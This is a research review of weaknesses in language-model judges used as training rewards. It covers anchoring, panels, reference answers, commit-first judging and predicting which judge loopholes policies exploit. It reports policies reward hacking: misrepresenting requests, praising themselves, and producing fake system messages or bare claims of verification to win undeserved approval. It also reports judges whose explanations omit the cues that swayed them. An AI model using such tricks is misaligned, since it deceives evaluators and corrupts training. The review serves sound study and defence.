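The examples brought average accuracy to 74%, again higher than the 64% without any cue, so they too did more than cancel the bias. However, they showed the judge the same kind of cue it was then tested on. Someone running a benchmark may know which cues to expect, but in training the policy keeps changing its responses and can find another cue when the judge is warned against one. Telling the judge to recompute the answer is a more general remedy, though a judge that has already seen an answer often fails to recompute it independently.

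### Policies trained against reasoning judges

Tests with fixed cues show how a judge reacts to phrases that researchers chose, but a policy in training can try many more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied such training on general user requests, most of which have no answer that a program could check. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality, and it rated each response from 0 to 9.

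They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's ratings. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and ratings (distillation), then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to gpt-oss-120b's. Finally, they used each judge to provide the reward for training three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

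Reasoning and non-reasoning judges scored similarly on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

Policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned near-maximum ratings from those judges, while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored highly with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, and most of the rise in gpt-oss-120b's ratings came late in training, after 700 to 1,000 steps.

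Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently misled the judge into giving those high ratings, which were undeserved. The policy gave a false account of what the task allowed and assessed its own response favourably, instead of doing what the user had asked. The self-assessment is a claim of self-verification like those He and colleagues found in *AdvancedIF*, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure its effect separately.

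The responses also swayed a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and about level with DeepSeek-R1, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Its responses also misrepresented the request and contained repeated self-praise. The Qwen policies from the first experiment did not score as highly on the benchmark.

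The policies trained with reasoning judges fooled gpt-oss-120b, the standard used to evaluate them, even though it is a reasoning judge itself and ran at its highest effort. Its high ratings therefore don't show that the reasoning judges succeeded. Two further experiments suggest why the policies fooled it.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues left out distillation and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b was only slightly lower, at 85.1 and 86.0, but policies trained against them behaved like those trained against non-reasoning judges. Their scores rose with the training judge and fell with gpt-oss-120b. Having the judge write out its thinking was therefore not enough to make a policy's gains transfer to gpt-oss-120b. A plausible explanation is that a distilled judge learns gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its thinking,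 so whatever fools one tends to fool the other.

The other experiment varied how much the judges reasoned. Judges based on the 8-billion-parameter model were trained on traces that gpt-oss-120b generated at low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Effort | Average length of the judge's thinking (tokens) | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

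Policies exploited the low-effort judge more severely than the medium-effort one, and gpt-oss-120b rated policies trained against either judge lower, on average, than those trained against the high-effort judge. More reasoning evidently made a judge harder to fool in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect, but it did not protect against responses that gpt-oss-120b itself misjudged. Giving non-reasoning judges a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b improved their agreement on the fixed test set but also did not prevent exploitation.

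Warnings didn't help either. Liu and colleagues had already added rules against manipulative responses to the judging prompt after preliminary experiments. They then rewrote the prompt to target the pattern they had found and put more rules in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize. After several attempts, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern. Stricter instructions had worked much better in *OPD Before RL*, but they also made the judge quote evidence for each criterion. The responses differed too, so the comparison can't show that quoting evidence would have worked here.

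### Whether the explanation reveals the cue

If judges' explanations named whatever had swayed their verdicts, developers could search them for mentions of endorsements or claims of checking. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether explanations from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash do this. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Labels stated who had written each text or when, and the researchers swapped the labels to see how the judges' choices changed.

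GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. This 30-point shift means the date decided at least 30% of the pairs, so accurate explanations would have mentioned it at least that often. Neither judge mentioned a date or author label in any explanation. They justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

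*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label, including the author's age and education. Most judges seldom or never mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points with the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. The two main exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. On factual questions, they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

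Judges also mentioned labels that had little or no effect on their choices. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 25% of its explanations for factual questions and Qwen3-235B in 46%, though their choices shifted by only 0 and 3 points. Searching explanations for mentions of labels would therefore have missed most of the influence of dates and wrongly flagged ethnicity in many cases. Averaged over all labels and judges, choices shifted more for stories (about 23 points) than for factual questions (18 points), but explanations mentioned the label less often for stories (2% of the time, compared with 10%).

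These studies ran the judges at a temperature of 0, so random variation is a much smaller concern than in THEATER. Their relevance to reasoning judges is less certain. The prompt asked for the verdict first and a brief reason second, so the explanation came too late to affect the verdict. A reasoning judge writes its thinking before the verdict, and in the restaurant example DeepSeek-R1 did mention the endorsement. The labels also described a text's origin rather than claiming that it was correct. The studies do show that an explanation written after the verdict can leave out a decisive cue, so the absence of a cue from the explanation is only weak evidence that no cue affected the verdict.

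Making a judge reason before its verdict doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the reasoning. The two protocols in *Faithful or Fabricated?* differ in this respect, and they had opposite effects on judges' sensitivity to an assertive tone. SCoT, which has the judge discuss criteria such as accuracy and fluency before deciding, increased it. Under PBP, which nearly removed it, the judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then has to base its scores on those notes alone, without changing them. Restricting the scores to fixed evidence is a plausible reason for the difference. But these judges were comparing summaries, where the original document supplies the evidence. A judge grading a derivation without a reference answer has no such document to quote, and if its notes record a faulty step as correct, it can't fix the mistake later.

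## Why a shown answer sways a judge that could solve the problem

GPT-4 misgraded an elementary problem that it could solve, so lack of skill cannot explain all of judges' false acceptances. To see what would help, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions under three prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a verdict as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct.

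With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. A second prompt, which told it to solve the problem independently before grading, reduced the failures to 6. For the third, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call, without seeing the responses, and then included that answer in the judging prompt as a reference. With this prompt, GPT-4 failed 3 times.

Twenty verdicts on ten questions are too few to distinguish 6 failures from 3 reliably, though the drop from 14 is probably real. The best clue to the cause comes from the second prompt, where in many cases GPT-4 wrote out its own solution but made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading. This is anchoring, in which the answer a judge is shown influences its own solution or verdict.

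### A hidden check on a model that grades itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a policy trains against a judge with this weakness. The same model, Qwen3-4B in the main runs, served as both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K, then judged each answer without a reference. Direct preference optimization then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The cycle ran twice.

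Zhou also compared every final answer with the answer key by exact match, but kept the results out of the prompts and training, so they show whether the policy is improving or only gaining more approval.

Qwen3-4B solves most such problems when it can reason at length, which would leave few wrong answers to study. So Zhou turned off its thinking and made it return only a final answer and a trace of its reasoning in a fixed format. This held accuracy to about 20% on the full test set of 1,319 questions.

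Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers, and 20.9% were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were correct, averaged over three runs. On a subset of 128 questions, the original, untrained judge's false-positive rate also rose, from 65% for the policy's answers before training to 89% for those after it, so a change in the judge during training does not fully explain the increase. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than one point. The wider gap therefore seems to have come from rewarding the judge's verdicts rather than from the training algorithm.

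The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so longer derivations do not explain the effect, though short ones might. The main text lists the judge's inputs as the question and the answer, but according to the appendix it also saw the policy's reasoning trace. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Zhou did not test the final answers alone, so the experiment can't separate the influence of a stated number from that of the steps behind it.

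### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct responses and a share f of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am.

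Before training, Qwen3-4B had a = 0.209, f = 0.651 and m = 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches 0.716 − 0.209. Training raised f to about 0.9 and left a almost unchanged, so the gap grew to 0.735.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. The table compares this ceiling, based on accuracy before training, with the gap Zhou measured after training. The third row uses a variant of GSM8K.

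| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The ceiling mostly restates the fact that a judge can't approve more than 100% of responses. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but the gap could exceed it only if accuracy fell during training, because Zhou calculates the ceiling from accuracy before training. The measured gaps are more informative. The gap reached more than 90% of its ceiling with reasoning suppressed and about half with full reasoning. On TruthfulQA with full reasoning, it was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

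A lenient judge can thus wrongly approve more answers when the policy is often wrong, though the judge's starting leniency also matters. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap between approval and accuracy grew less than it had with Qwen3-4B.

### Other judges and panels of judges

To test whether a policy had learned the quirks of one judge, Zhou had other models grade the same answers from before and after training. The figures are percentages from one of the three runs, and the acceptance rates for correct answers are calculated from the differences Zhou reports.

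| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, before | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
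| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 43.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 63.8 |

The errors clearly transferred to the larger Qwen models and to Gemma, but less clearly to Llama. Llama's acceptance rate rose 9 points for wrong answers and fell 10 points for correct ones, so it became worse at telling them apart but not more lenient overall.

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers. This was the mildest of three runs, and the average across them rose from 44% to 65%.

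Requiring a unanimous verdict works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible and half look odd, and that each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the odd ones. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers. All three accept 51.2% of the plausible answers and 0.8% of the odd ones, or 26% overall, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three judges accept 51.2% of them.

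Zhou's measurements are consistent with this, though the dependence was milder. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Zhou also proves that no voting rule avoids the problem if every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, and if an extra vote to accept never changes the panel's verdict to a rejection. The proof doesn't cover a judge that works out its own answer or a program that tests the submitted one, because plausibility need not affect their verdicts.

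Using the panel as the reward raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted 85% of the policy's wrong answers as correct, up from 56%.

Other studies of panels have had mixed results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of three LLM judges, which never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison favours the single judge, because it was chosen as the most accurate on the same data. But the judges clearly shared errors. On 92 items from the medical benchmark HealthBench that a different kind of grader had got wrong, they repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that combining three judges improved agreement with human graders, to a kappa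 of 0.79. Those judges had reference answers, so their mistakes may have depended less on what looked right.

Human labels may help more than extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, in which most of the 14 judges almost always approved the feedback, whether or not it was correct. A statistical correction fitted to human labels produced smaller worst-case errors than any of the panels of judges tested.

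### Making the judge commit to an answer

In the ordinary prompt, Zhou already instructed the judge to solve the problem independently. Zhou also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the response if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers on the 128-question subset.

In commit-first judging, the judge sees the response but must write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two. It accepts the response only if the answers match. Under this rule, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was right 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

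Hiding the response while the judge solved the problem worked about equally well. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set.

Zhou concludes that anchoring was the cause, because the same model saw the same response and only the order of work changed. But two other things may have mattered, and one is the rule for acceptance. The ordinary judge accepted any response it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could work out the right answer and still accept a different one, which commit-first judging doesn't allow.

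The other is room to reason before scoring. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so a judge that followed that order scored before writing any reasoning. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems alone, but only about 20% when it had to answer in the policy's short format. The ordinary judge may therefore not have had its own answer when it scored the one it was shown.

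The same concern applies to a later comparison, in which Zhou had Qwen3-4B grade answers from a trained Gemma policy. Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, and at most 1% when it solved the problems first, with up to 2,048 tokens to think and write. A cleaner test would give both judges the same token limit and matching rule, and vary only whether the judge can see the response while it works.

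GPT-4's copied mistakes are better evidence of anchoring in the strict sense, because GPT-4 did write a solution. They also suggest that a judge can commit to an answer and still be anchored if it can see the response while it works. Hiding the response until the judge has answered removes that risk.

### The argument from independence

Zhou explains the success of commit-first judging with a short argument. It has two premises:

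1. The judge reaches its own final answer independently of the response.
2. The judge accepts the response only if the two final answers match exactly.

Suppose the response is wrong. By the second premise, the judge accepts it only after reaching the same wrong answer, so the judge must have failed to solve the problem. By the first premise, seeing the response did not make that failure more likely. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore no greater than the judge's ordinary error rate:

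false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. With s at 0.93, the ceiling is 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower because being wrong is not enough. The judge has to make the same mistake as the policy.

If the first premise fails, the judge still accepts a wrong response only when its own answer is wrong. But this can happen more often than the judge errs when working alone, because seeing a mistake can lead it to make new errors. The second premise needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, because two correct proofs or essays will seldom match.

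The definition of s also matters, because the problems a policy gets wrong are usually harder than average. This makes little difference in Zhou's experiment. The policy got about 80% of the questions wrong, so even if all of the judge's errors fell on those questions, its error rate there would be about 9%. But if a policy gets only 5% of its questions wrong and the judge fails on 7%, the judge could fail on every question the policy got wrong, and the ceiling would be 100%.

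The ceiling of 1 − s applies to the false-positive rate. Multiplying it by the share of wrong responses gives a ceiling on the gap between approval and accuracy, which can be compared with the earlier ceiling of 1 − a. With independent commitment, the gap can be at most 0.791 × 0.07, or about 0.055, compared with 0.791 for a judge that simply scores what it sees.

Zhou also uses the bound in reverse, as a test for anchoring. The judge with the stricter prompt had a false-positive rate of 0.719, which is 0.649 above the ceiling. Zhou calculates from this excess that the judge's own answer contained at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information from the shown answer. But the derivation requires an exact-match rule, which that judge did not use, so Zhou applies the figure only to the extent that the judge really solved the problem and then compared answers. A judge that skipped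 solving the problem could also have a high false-positive rate.

Independent solving prevented false approval when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the original runs with a judge that could not see the response while it solved the problem, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same. With longer training, the policy might still learn to earn reward by reproducing the judge's own mistakes.

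### Where committing first stops working

Zhou is the paper's only author, and the central experiment combines grade-school arithmetic with suppressed reasoning. Results were less consistent in a second set of five runs, which used Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no gain in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two. In the three runs where approval rose, the policy's responses became longer instead of shorter, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Length could therefore have contributed to the rise in approval with Gemma, though it doesn't explain the Qwen result.

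Programming gives a more realistic test, because Zhou let the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, reason at length. With no training, it wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. A judge then picked the program it rated best from sets of one to 16 candidates. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its approval and the true success rate grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.588 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

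Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong, so they were a bad standard for judging the programs. The numerical bound doesn't apply here because different programs can solve the same problem, so the judge has to decide whether its own approach agrees with the one it sees.

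The wording of the instructions also mattered. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many of the same programs that its gap was −0.106, compared with +0.722 with a lenient prompt. Since the programs were identical, this difference came entirely from the judge.

### Reference answers as a remedy

A judge given a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. Human experts then graded 1,200 responses to these questions and to 40 corrected questions from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Five of the six models that wrote the responses also served as judges.

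Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. Every judge improved when given references written by people, and the small Qwen2.5-7B with these references could outperform GPT-4o without them.

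However, a polished but wrong reference can mislead a judge much as a polished wrong response can. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 that were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They also edited correct references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with the edited one.

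More recent judges are also generous without a reference. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report that judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers in all three languages they studied. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people checked. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on the judge without references. Numerical ratings are generous too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the scores that 12 judges gave without a reference clustered near the top of the scale.

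A single reference is less suitable when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) of 0.919 on 500 pairs of answers when given a reference, and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge. Part of this gain arose because the correct answers repeated the reference. On summaries, however, a reference led the judge to flag more sentences that contained no error, presumably because a good summary can differ from the reference. The evidence of harm is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods.

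### When the judge overrides the reference

Zhao and colleagues' empty responses showed that even a reference-based judge can be fooled. This may happen because the judge trusts its own answer more than the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer, then showed the judge two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The instructions defined correctness as agreement with the reference, so the judge should have accepted only the response that matched the replacement.

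Many judges didn't. On science questions from the SciQ dataset, with replacements drawn at random from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table gives results for several judges after the swap, in percent.

| Judge | Accepts the response that matches the new reference | Rejects the response that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
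| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 94.4 | 74.6 |

GPT-4o and the Qwen3 judges without thinking mostly rejected responses that matched the new reference. With thinking, the Qwen3 judges accepted those responses, but often accepted the original answer too. Qwen3-4B with thinking accepted 76% of the responses that contradicted its reference. In training, this error would be more harmful than rejecting matching responses, because it rewards responses the judge should reject.

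The failures depended on what the judge already knew. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops when the replacement was plausible, and when the question concerned a fact that changes often. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, though this helped when the replacement was plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

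These references were deliberately false and sometimes absurd. One named an actor, Bing Russell, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In practice, it matters more whether a judge will accept a correct reference that differs from its own answer, and another of their experiments bears on this. They took questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with both references. So judges did not generally overrule a reference just because they had answered differently, perhaps because they were less sure of those answers. Krumdick and colleagues' edited references also looked plausible, which may be why they had so much influence.

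### Problems the judge cannot solve

Having the judge commit to its own answer first fails when it can't solve the problem, and new research questions have no reference answer to check against. *LiveBench* (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo made too many errors to be usable as a judge of competition mathematics and logic puzzles.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose grading a solution by its consequences. A correct solution to a hard problem should contain a method that also helps with similar problems. They therefore give a model the original problem and one candidate solution, then ask it to solve related questions whose answers are known. The candidate's score is

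U(C) = the average share of attempts in which the model solves a related question after reading candidate C.

Suppose the model solves the related questions in 60% of its attempts after reading one solution and in 35% after reading another. The first solution ranks higher, although nobody has checked either one directly. In one example, the problem asks for a number connected with an algebraic structure, and a wrong solution confuses two ways of counting the structure's parts. A model that uses this method on a related structure should get a wrong number there too, which won't match the answer key.

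They tested the method on research-level problems written by mathematicians, each with nine solutions from language models, four correct and five wrong. As an ordinary judge, gpt-oss-120b ranked a correct solution first on 67.2% of problems, compared with 44% expected by chance. Scoring by consequences raised this to 76.3%. It also raised the probability of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one (the area under the curve, or AUC) from 71.4% to 79.6%. The ordinary judge had 64 attempts at each rating, so that both methods used about the same computation.

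The results were more mixed for Qwen3-235B. It ranked a correct solution first for 73.4% of problems, up from 62.6%, but its AUC rose only from 69.5% to 71.4%, and it did worse at placing correct solutions among its top five. For the models overall, the method separated correct and wrong solutions more widely than ordinary judging did, even on problems that the solving model usually failed. Son and colleagues also report that the method was less sensitive to style and to statements that sound authoritative. This is to be expected, because a claim that a proof has been checked gives the solver nothing to use on the next problem.

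A wrong solution can still score well if its only error is in the last calculation, and a correct solution that shows little of its method may score badly. Getting enough related questions is a larger obstacle. Here mathematicians wrote at most two per problem and earned about $600 for each package of a problem, its related questions and their solutions. That cost may be acceptable for checking a few important results, but a training run that grades thousands of new questions would need a much cheaper source.

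## How easily a trained policy comes to produce the cues

A weakness in a judge harms training only once the policy starts to exploit it. How easily that happens depends on how long the cue is, how likely the policy is to produce it before any reward has encouraged it, and what penalty, if any, it incurs.

The cues require few extra words. An opener that replaces an answer shortens the response, and a claim of self-verification adds a sentence. A displayed derivation is long, but a policy that explains its answers writes one anyway. Penalties mostly exist for cues that someone has foreseen, as when He and colleagues added a criterion against self-evaluation to every rubric. It is harder to guess how likely the policy is to produce a cue at all. GRPO can only raise the probability of responses that the policy samples, so a phrase that never appears in them gets no reward, even if the judge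 would always accept it.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the policy's propensity for the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of rewarded responses with that pattern to expect in each step at the start of training.

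Their runs used 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem, so N was 256. A policy that produces a pattern in 1.2% of responses writes it about three times a step. If the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about 1.8 times a step (256 × 0.012 × 0.60). That exposure is just under 1.92, the lowest at which a policy exploited a pattern in the 36 main runs.

An ordinary policy starts far below this level. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced any of 14 known patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted every one, the policy would receive only 256 × 19/174,760, or less than 0.03, rewards per step from them. In a control run of 76,800 responses against a judge known to be vulnerable, the policy produced the patterns five times and exploited none of them.

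### Fourteen planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers with each pattern. They made three starting policies, rotating the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each level. The patterns included the opener "Thought process:", several bare claims that the answer was correct, stray symbols, gibberish and fake instructions to the judge.

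The researchers tested seven reference-based judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. To measure false-positive rates, they gave each judge the patterns as answers to 471 mathematics problems. They then trained the policies for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

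The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it was highest on neither factor.

These 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, tested the product more directly. In each, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure came first all six times. The table shows one run from each of the three pairs.

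| Judge | Pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced analysis found the answer correct | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer, with no proof | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer, with no proof | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | 60 |
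| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A single opening brace | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | 50 |

The same judge accepted the claim about theorems 90% of the time in two runs, but the claim lost to a rival pattern in one run and beat a different one in the other. The runs differed only in the rival pattern and in how readily the policy produced the claim, so an audit of the judge alone could not have predicted both results.

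The false-positive rate is still a good predictor of which patterns policies will exploit. In the 24 runs with Lyu and colleagues' four main judges, the AUC for telling exploited patterns from the rest was 97.4% for exposure and 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. One verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (a balanced accuracy of 97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 37%. With hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

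Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In the last run in the table, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after the brace and had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses consist of the brace, the average reward in a group approaches the brace's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread. A pattern's false-positive rate therefore matters more as training goes on, provided the policy still samples that pattern.

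### Why exploitation came only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues had the untrained policy try each problem eight times. They classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy learned to exploit a pattern in the run on hard problems. No run on easy problems led to exploitation, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4.

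The advantage formula explains most of this. Suppose that the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a problem. The mean reward is q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), using the version of the formula that divides by seven rather than eight. An accepted response then has an advantage of

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one response in eight, that response's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each accepted response has an advantage of about 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

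Rejections matter too. A pattern with false-positive rate f earns (1 − q)/s when the judge accepts it and −q/s when the judge rejects it, where s is the standard deviation. Its average advantage is

f(1 − q)/s − (1 − f)q/s = (f − q)/s.

A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.9 when q is 0.21, as on the hard problems. When q is 0.64, as on the easy ones, the advantage is about −0.1, so training makes the pattern rarer. When most honest answers are right, a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts honest answers. The average advantage weighted by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUC of 99.3%.

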